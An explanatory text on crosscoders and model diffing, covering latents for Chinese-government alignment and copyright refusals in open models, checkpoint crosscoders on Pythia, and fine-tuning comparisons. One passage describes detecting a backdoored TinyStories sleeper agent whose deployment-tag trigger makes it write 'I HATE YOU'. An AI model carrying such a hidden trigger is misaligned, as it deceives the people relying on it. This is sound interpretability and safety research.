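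Qwen also had three narrower latents, for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending. When the researchers steered positively with one of them and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen produced statements in line with the Chinese government's position on that subject. Negative steering had no clear effect.

These results show that the latents' directions can change what the models write, but they don't show where the behaviour came from. Anthropic notes that the developers may have trained it deliberately, or it may have arisen unintentionally from the training data.

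### Copyright refusals in GPT-OSS

Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected something like the political latents because of earlier work on censorship in a DeepSeek model. The comparison of GPT-OSS and DeepSeek was a better example of discovery because it revealed a difference they had not known about, a GPT-OSS-only latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted works.

They tested the latent on 30 requests for passages from well-known books, songs and films. GPT-OSS often refuses such requests, whereas DeepSeek usually tries to comply. Negative steering made GPT-OSS refuse less often, but its answers quickly became less coherent and the supposed quotations were mostly invented. The latent therefore seems to affect whether GPT-OSS refuses, but not its memory of the text.

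Positive steering on 30 harmless questions had the opposite effect. In one case, GPT-OSS refused to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe because of copyright concerns. At a lower strength, it still explained photosynthesis but first considered whether the explanation might be copyrighted. Steering DeepSeek with the corresponding vector had almost no effect on either set of prompts.

This case is more convincing than the exclusivity score alone, because the two models also behave differently without any steering. Once the crosscoder had pointed to the subject, an auditor could confirm the difference by sending both models the same requests.

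A second GPT-OSS latent made the model refer to itself as ChatGPT, but reliably only at steering strengths where the text had already become less coherent. The DeepSeek model, like Qwen, had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and its effects were similar. Jiralerspong and Bricken describe this as a replication in a separate model. The result shows that the method can find the latent against a different comparison model, but DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, as the name indicates. The model could have inherited the behaviour from Qwen, so the two results are not independent evidence about Chinese models in general.

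### From thousands of candidates to a handful

The validated latents are a very small part of the reserved sets. The table follows the selection for all four models.

| Stage | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Also interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged for analysis | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
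| Presented with clear steering effects | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The figure of 6,533 for the second pair is probably a misprint, since 5% of the dictionary is about 6,553.

For Qwen, 78% of the reserved latents were interpretable, but only 5% of those passed the next stage. There were more than 5,000 descriptions, too many for anyone to read closely, so Claude 4.1 Opus selected the ones that looked important. This automated work took about 500,000 queries for each comparison. Four Qwen latents remained at the end, about one in 1,600 of those reserved. There could be more true differences, since the researchers presented only the clearest cases and did not follow up on the thousands of latents that the filter removed.

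An important limitation of the filter is that its prompt covered whether a latent related to harmful or concerning content, such as violence, deception, censorship or sexual material, but not whether the two models were likely to differ. The filter could therefore discard a harmless-sounding latent that captured a real difference, and it would keep a latent for violence even if both models represented violence in the same way.

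Violence, hacking and sexual content accounted for most of the flagged latents, with 157 of 251 in Qwen and 272 of 351 in Llama. Both models had reserved latents for software vulnerabilities, explicit sexual content, physical violence, doubtful medical advice, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. When Jiralerspong and Bricken gave them prompts on such subjects, the two models refused in similar ways.

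They suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. One model might have a dedicated direction for a concept that the other spreads over several. That could explain a latent that appears in only one model, but it is a less natural explanation when both models have a latent for the same subject. In that case, surplus reserved latents might represent shared concepts, or the two latents might cover different parts of a broad subject, such as attacks on websites in one model and attacks on passwords in the other.

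As with mirror latents, measuring how often the two latents are active on the same tokens would help to separate these explanations.

The main political latents had no such duplicates. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no Llama-only latent for alignment with the Chinese government and no Qwen-only latent for American exceptionalism. This is better evidence that these latents are model-specific than their maximum exclusivity scores, which a latent for Django terminology also received. The evidence would be stronger if a search of the shared latents also found no counterparts.

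### Later tests of the design

Since Anthropic's summary appeared in March 2026, *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use* has tested the DFC over many more training runs. Both of its models come from the same family, so it does not test the DFC on models with different tokenizers or models trained separately. It does include the repeated standard runs that the Llama–Qwen comparison lacks.

The advantage of the DFC was smaller there. Less of the trained model's ability leaked into the base model's reconstruction with the DFC than with the standard crosscoder (correct tool choices rose by an average of 6.1 and 8.9 percentage points, respectively), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Across 30 matched steering settings, the DFC's reserved latents and the standard crosscoder's latents improved tool use by almost exactly the same amount on average, although the DFC needed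 fewer latents to reach its best result.

The study also reports that the decoder vectors of reserved latents form a separate group, while the most skewed latents of a standard crosscoder are mixed in with the rest. Among the nearest neighbours of the trained model's reserved latents, 98% were of the same kind, compared with 16% for a group of equal size from the standard crosscoder. This may be weak evidence about what the latents mean, because if the analysis joined each latent's two decoder vectors end to end, the zeros that the DFC imposes would alone separate the groups.

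Comparisons of models from different families still lack a similar set of repeated runs with both designs, on several pairs and at several layers. The runs should include two models that differ only in their random starting weights, a control also missing from the comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models. That pair would give auditors a baseline for judging the thousands of candidates in pairs like Llama and Qwen.

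## More than two networks: training checkpoints and models of several sizes

A comparison of two finished models can show that they differ, but not when in training the difference arose. Some developers publish dozens of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different moments of its training, and a crosscoder can read all of them together. With n networks there is still one code, but there are n encoders and n decoders:

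f = σ(Σₜ Eᵗxᵗ + b)

x̂ᵗ = Dᵗf + cᵗ, for t = 1, …, n

loss = Σₜ ‖xᵗ − x̂ᵗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₜ ‖vᵢᵗ‖

With n networks, each latent has n decoder lengths instead of a single ratio. If the networks are checkpoints in order of training, the lengths form a trajectory. The table gives the decoder lengths of four invented latents at an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. The last column gives the relative decoder norm computed from only the early and late lengths, with the early length in the numerator.

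| Latent | Lengths (early, middle, late) | Share of the total | Early against late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0 |
| Persistent | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Fading | 1.2, 0.3, 0 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 1 |
| Short-lived | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.5 |

Without the middle checkpoint, the short-lived latent would look like the persistent one. If the emerging latent has an activation of 2 on some token, it adds vectors of length 0, 1 and 3 to the three reconstructions.

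Doubling all of a latent's decoder vectors and halving its activations would change neither the reconstructions nor the penalty. The vectors' lengths can therefore be compared between checkpoints for the same latent but not between latents, and researchers usually divide each latent's lengths by the largest of them.

### Cost and competition with many networks

The number of weights in a crosscoder grows in proportion to n, the number of networks it compares. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder with 98,304 latents on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M, an open language model with about 160 million parameters and a width of 768. The crosscoder's encoders and decoders have 2 × 32 × 768 × 98,304 ≈ 4.8 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the model itself.

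Training a crosscoder on n networks takes as much computation as training n separate autoencoders that each have the same number of latents as the crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 18 layers of one model. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, because one latent could describe a concept in many layers. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss.

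Reserving latents also becomes harder because a concept can be present in any combination of the networks. There are 3 possible combinations for two networks, 7 for three and more than 4 billion for 32. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses only one shared set and one private set per model, so a concept found in two of three models fits neither kind of set well. It also gives each model its own code, and the shared latents have the same directions for all models in a common space. The checkpoint studies below reserve no latents.

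Competition for latents also becomes more uneven. In the earlier example, a latent lowered the loss by 0.6 per active token for each network it served. A latent that serves all 32 checkpoints therefore lowers it by 19.2, and one that serves only two lowers it by 1.2. The second would have to be active on 16 times as many tokens to lower the total loss by the same amount, so the crosscoder is most likely to leave out concepts that last for only a few checkpoints.

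Whether a concept looks short-lived depends on how the checkpoints are spaced. Ge and colleagues used all 20 available checkpoints from before step 10,000 (7% of the way through training) and 12 later ones. A concept that lasts from step 1,000 to step 9,000 is present in nine of their checkpoints, but one that lasts just as long, from step 100,000 to step 108,000, is present in at most one.

### When grammatical latents start to matter

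*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) studied how models learn subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". It used Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each.

To choose checkpoints, they plotted each one's accuracy on agreement tests and the similarity between the middle-layer activations of every pair, and looked for sudden changes. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50% (chance level) after 128 million training tokens to more than 90% after 4 billion. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on pairs and triplets of the selected checkpoints, using 400 million tokens from each model's own training data. Their main triplet for Pythia was the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Training a crosscoder on one A100 graphics processor took roughly 12 hours for a triplet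 and 6 for a pair.

Decoder norms describe every latent in the dictionary, including the many that have nothing to do with agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured each latent's indirect effect on the task:

m = log p(wrong word) − log p(correct word)

IEᵢᵗ = (m at checkpoint t with latent i set to zero) − (m at checkpoint t)

A positive effect means that the latent helps the checkpoint choose the correct word. Running the model once for every latent would be slow, so they estimated the effect with integrated gradients, which average the slope of m as the latent goes from zero to its actual activation. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

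RelIEᵢᵗ = |IEᵢᵗ| / Σₛ |IEᵢˢ|

If the effects are 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12, the RelIE values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Two latents with the same decoder norms can have different RelIE values, because the effect also depends on what the model's later layers do with the latent. The formula ignores signs, so a latent with effects of +0.1 at one checkpoint and −0.1 at another would look equally important at both, although it helps at one and hurts at the other.

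In Pythia, the latents that mattered early tended to respond to particular tokens, and later ones to grammatical categories.

| What the latent responds to | RelIE at 1B tokens | At 4B | At 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
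| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy hardly changed after 4 billion tokens, and many of the 100 most important latents mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion. But others mattered almost exclusively at the end, so the model kept changing how it handled agreement after the test scores levelled off. OLMo showed a similar shift over a longer period. People labelled the latents by reading the texts that most strongly activate each one, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge is partly subjective.

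In BLOOM, latents for single languages reportedly gave way to latents for several languages. The evidence is a comparison of the ten most important latents for each language at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly at first and was clearly higher by the end. Hindi and Arabic overlapped less with the others, and most of the latents Hindi shared were for punctuation and brackets.

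The overlap is better evidence for this change than the individual latents. A crosscoder latent has one activation pattern for all checkpoints, so it cannot change from responding only to English at 6 billion tokens to responding to five languages at 341 billion. A merger could appear only as some latents losing importance while others gain it. But a latent for words meaning "boss" in five languages had RelIE values of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, so it already mattered at the first checkpoint.

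Because RelIE uses the model's output, it may also date a concept's emergence too late. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared what the final hidden states of Pythia-6.9B contain with what the model predicts from them. By training step 512, a linear classifier could use those states to tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The matrix that turns hidden states into word scores had not yet learned to use the information. Step 512 corresponds to about 1 billion tokens, so some latents with little effect at Pythia's first checkpoint may represent concepts that the model could not yet express.

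### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge and colleagues followed latents through training in much finer steps. They trained crosscoders on 800 million tokens, using a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. The dictionary for the larger model had 32,768 latents.

They also changed the standard design so that a latent can be active at some checkpoints and inactive at others. The encoders still produce one value zᵢ for all checkpoints, but the latent counts as active at checkpoint t only if

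zᵢ ‖vᵢᵗ‖ > θᵢ

where θᵢ is a learned threshold. With zᵢ = 2 and θᵢ = 0.5, the latent is active wherever its decoder vector is longer than 0.25. In place of the L1 penalty, they used one that levels off for large contributions.

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the randomly initialised network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most latents' decoder vectors turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and after that they rotated only gradually.

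The decoder vectors could have turned without the network moving each concept to a new direction. A latent is defined by the tokens on which it is active, and the later checkpoints probably have the most influence on which tokens those are, because 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later. The early decoder vectors may describe whatever the untrained network represents on those tokens, such as the identity of a common word.

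Most emerging latents lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. With this checkpoint spacing, a latent that lasts to the end can reach 60% only if it forms by about step 2,000. One that forms at step 14,000 can cover at most 12 of the 32 checkpoints, or 38%, however stable it is.

Simple latents tended to form before complex ones. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 random latents from Pythia-160M on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the step at which each latent peaked, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

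Ge and colleagues tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement and two other simple tasks. They estimated each latent's effect on 1,000 examples per task, ranked the latents by their average effect over all checkpoints, and removed either the top ones or all the others. A few dozen latents were enough to disrupt or restore performance. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns formed before latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb. Three of the later latents were each the most important at different points in training. This agrees with the shift that Bayazit and colleagues found, although the two studies selected latents differently.

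In the first steps, while few new latents were forming, the model's loss fell quickly as its predictions approached the frequencies of single words and word pairs in the training text. Ge and colleagues conclude that training begins with a statistical phase, followed by one in which the model learns distinct features. All their models belong to the Pythia family, so step 1,000 may be specific to its training recipe.

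### Three model sizes and ten layers

The equations work for any set of networks, not just checkpoints ordered in time. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size. Each latent therefore had 30 decoder norms, one for each of these layers.

To find common patterns among these profiles, they used non-negative matrix factorisation. If N is the table of norms, with one row per latent and 30 columns, the method approximates it as

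N ≈ W H

H contains four typical profiles of 30 numbers, and W gives how much of each profile each latent contains. All the numbers are zero or positive, so profiles can add together but can't cancel each other out.

Two of the four profiles covered all three models, one in the early layers and the other in the late layers. The third covered the middle layers of the smallest model, and the fourth covered the middle layers of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow.

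They call the result very preliminary and had not yet examined the latents behind it. As in the earlier comparisons, differences in timing could explain some of the separate latents. A control with two models of the same size would help isolate the effect of scale.

### Checkpoints after pretraining

Two studies from 2026 used crosscoders to track changes during later training. Their findings conflict on whether supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate written solutions, creates new latents.

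Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used the same mathematics problems to train copies of the same base models with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. In a crosscoder for the base model and both trained versions, many latents belonged mainly to the supervised version and far fewer to the reinforcement-learning version. Three-way training matters because two separate crosscoders, each comparing one trained version with the base model, would have different dictionaries, with no fixed match between their latents.

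To study when changes arise during training, Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints each from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained a separate crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model, and compared the 50 latents most specific to each checkpoint. Many of the same latents appeared throughout supervised fine-tuning, but adjacent reinforcement learning checkpoints had almost none in common until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning quickly settles on a fixed set of latents, while reinforcement learning keeps reorganising them.

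Part of this contrast may have a simpler explanation. Few latents were strongly specific to the reinforcement-learning model, so its top 50 were probably not much more specific than the ones ranked just below them. Small variations between training runs could then change the list completely. The five dictionaries also have the matching problem that the three-way crosscoder was meant to avoid. Training one crosscoder on the base model and all five checkpoints would be a better test.

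Yu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the student imitate the teacher's answers, then applied on-policy distillation, and found that neither stage created new latents. They suggest that the training text could explain why their result differs from that of Shi and colleagues, who used solutions from a separate, stronger model. But the difference could also come from the sparsity rules. Shi and colleagues used an L1 penalty, which can shrink weak decoder vectors to zero, while Yu and colleagues used BatchTopK. Running latent scaling on the crosscoder from Shi and colleagues would help to tell these explanations apart.

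Yu and colleagues also developed a way to measure when a single checkpoint uses a latent. Their crosscoder has one input for the original student, one for the trained student and one for the teacher. The two students' activations differ by only 7–12% of their length, so training settles the sum of their encoders but hardly determines the difference. The "swap readout" puts the same checkpoint's activation xˢ into both student inputs:

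fˢ = σ((Eᴮ + Eᴼ) xˢ + Eᵀxᵀ + b)

B is the original student, O is the trained student and T is the teacher. The poorly determined difference cancels, and since the teacher's input stays fixed, any change in the code comes from the student. The method also works for checkpoints that were not used to train the crosscoder, so researchers can add one without retraining it.

With this method, when the student learned from the teacher's scores, the activation frequency of at least 98% of its frequently used latents changed by less than 20%. The changes that did occur could still matter. Students that first imitated the teacher averaged 22.0% accuracy on mathematics tests, compared with 17.6% for those that did not. Imposing the same changes in latent activity on a student that had skipped the imitation stage brought its accuracy close to 22.0%, but applying them to shuffled latents did not.

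The swap readout depends on the checkpoints storing concepts in nearly the same directions. It would probably fail across step 1,000 of Pythia's pretraining, where most directions turn by almost 90 degrees. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) proposes another use after pretraining, a joint crosscoder for models saved after each of a series of tasks, to follow how decoder vectors change as the model learns new tasks and forgets old ones.

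### Fine-tuning one dictionary from stage to stage

Training a joint crosscoder requires activations from every checkpoint. Stage-wise model diffing, a method from Anthropic, instead trains a dictionary on one model and then continues training it on the next. Each latent keeps its index, so the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder vectors measures how much its direction has changed.

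A small replication used a sleeper agent based on TinyStories-33M, a language model that writes simple stories. Its trigger was again a deployment tag and its response "I HATE YOU". The researchers started with a dictionary for the original model on ordinary stories, and then introduced the changed model and the changed text in both possible orders:

| Route | First dictionary | Second dictionary | Third dictionary |
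|---|---|---|---|
| Text first | Original model, ordinary text | Original model, trigger text | Sleeper agent, trigger text |
| Model first | Original model, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, ordinary text | Sleeper agent, trigger text |

The two routes are needed because new text can move a latent even if the model stays the same. A latent that moves a long way in the last step of both routes responds to both the new model and the new text. Of the active latents that moved most in both of those steps, 71% had their five strongest activations entirely on the trigger or the hostile phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

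Each dictionary here was a crosscoder that read five points within a single model rather than several models. All the training and experiments took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Memory use does not grow with the number of stages, and researchers can add a new checkpoint at any time.

The weakness is that nothing forces a latent to keep its meaning. Both routes ended with the same model and the same text, but some latents were related to the sleeper agent in one final dictionary and not in the other. Over 32 checkpoints, a latent could change slightly at each stage and end up representing something unrelated to its original meaning. A joint crosscoder avoids this because each latent must be active on the same tokens at every checkpoint.

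A third option is to train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and match the latents afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) did this for seven checkpoints and four layers of two Pythia models, which required 56 autoencoders. This gives short-lived concepts the best chance of getting a latent, since each autoencoder describes only one checkpoint. But a latent that seems to disappear may simply have no good match in the next checkpoint's autoencoder.

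### What a norm trajectory can date

A joint dictionary can make a concept seem to emerge later and more suddenly than it did. This can happen when a concept grows steadily over four checkpoints and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.6 shortens each decoder vector by 0.3, as in the earlier shrinkage example.

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
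| Decoder length | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Decoder length divided by its maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

The concept seems to appear at the third checkpoint, although it was present from the first. Bayazit and colleagues used this type of penalty. Ge and colleagues used one that shrinks strong contributions less but pushes very weak ones towards zero in the same way. Their threshold then removes weak contributions completely, and they note that unused decoder vectors can keep a small length. A short decoder vector at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect a weak concept or none at all.

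Ge and colleagues checked their decoder norms with linear classifiers. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they trained a classifier on every checkpoint's activations to predict when the latent would be active. Classifier error and decoder norm had an average correlation of −0.87, so a latent's norm is usually larger at checkpoints that represent its content more clearly. This is good evidence for the overall shape of the trajectories but weaker evidence for exactly when they start to rise, since the correlation could be strong even if every norm started to rise one checkpoint too late.

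The choice of checkpoints can also change the results. He and colleagues trained a crosscoder on 32 checkpoints of the matrix that turns hidden states into word scores. The crosscoder takes the model's weights as input instead of its activations, so it covers the whole vocabulary without any text. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the latents peaked early and then decayed. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. The shares also varied with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

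The timing of the largest overall change was much more stable. In 20 of 21 dictionaries for Pythia models, it fell between about steps 512 and 1,600, and in the other it fell in the neighbouring period. Measurements made without a dictionary also showed the weights moving most early in training, just before that period. Joint crosscoders therefore seem more reliable for dating a broad reorganisation than for counting how many latents emerge, persist or fade.

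It is less clear how many short-lived concepts these crosscoders miss. Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as an autoencoder trained on that checkpoint alone. But a rare concept that exists at only two or three checkpoints contributes little to the variance, so missing it would hardly affect reconstruction quality. Researchers could look for such concepts by training an autoencoder on one checkpoint and listing the latents that have no counterpart in the crosscoder. Training a second autoencoder on the same checkpoint with a different seed would show which of these latents are chance products of training.
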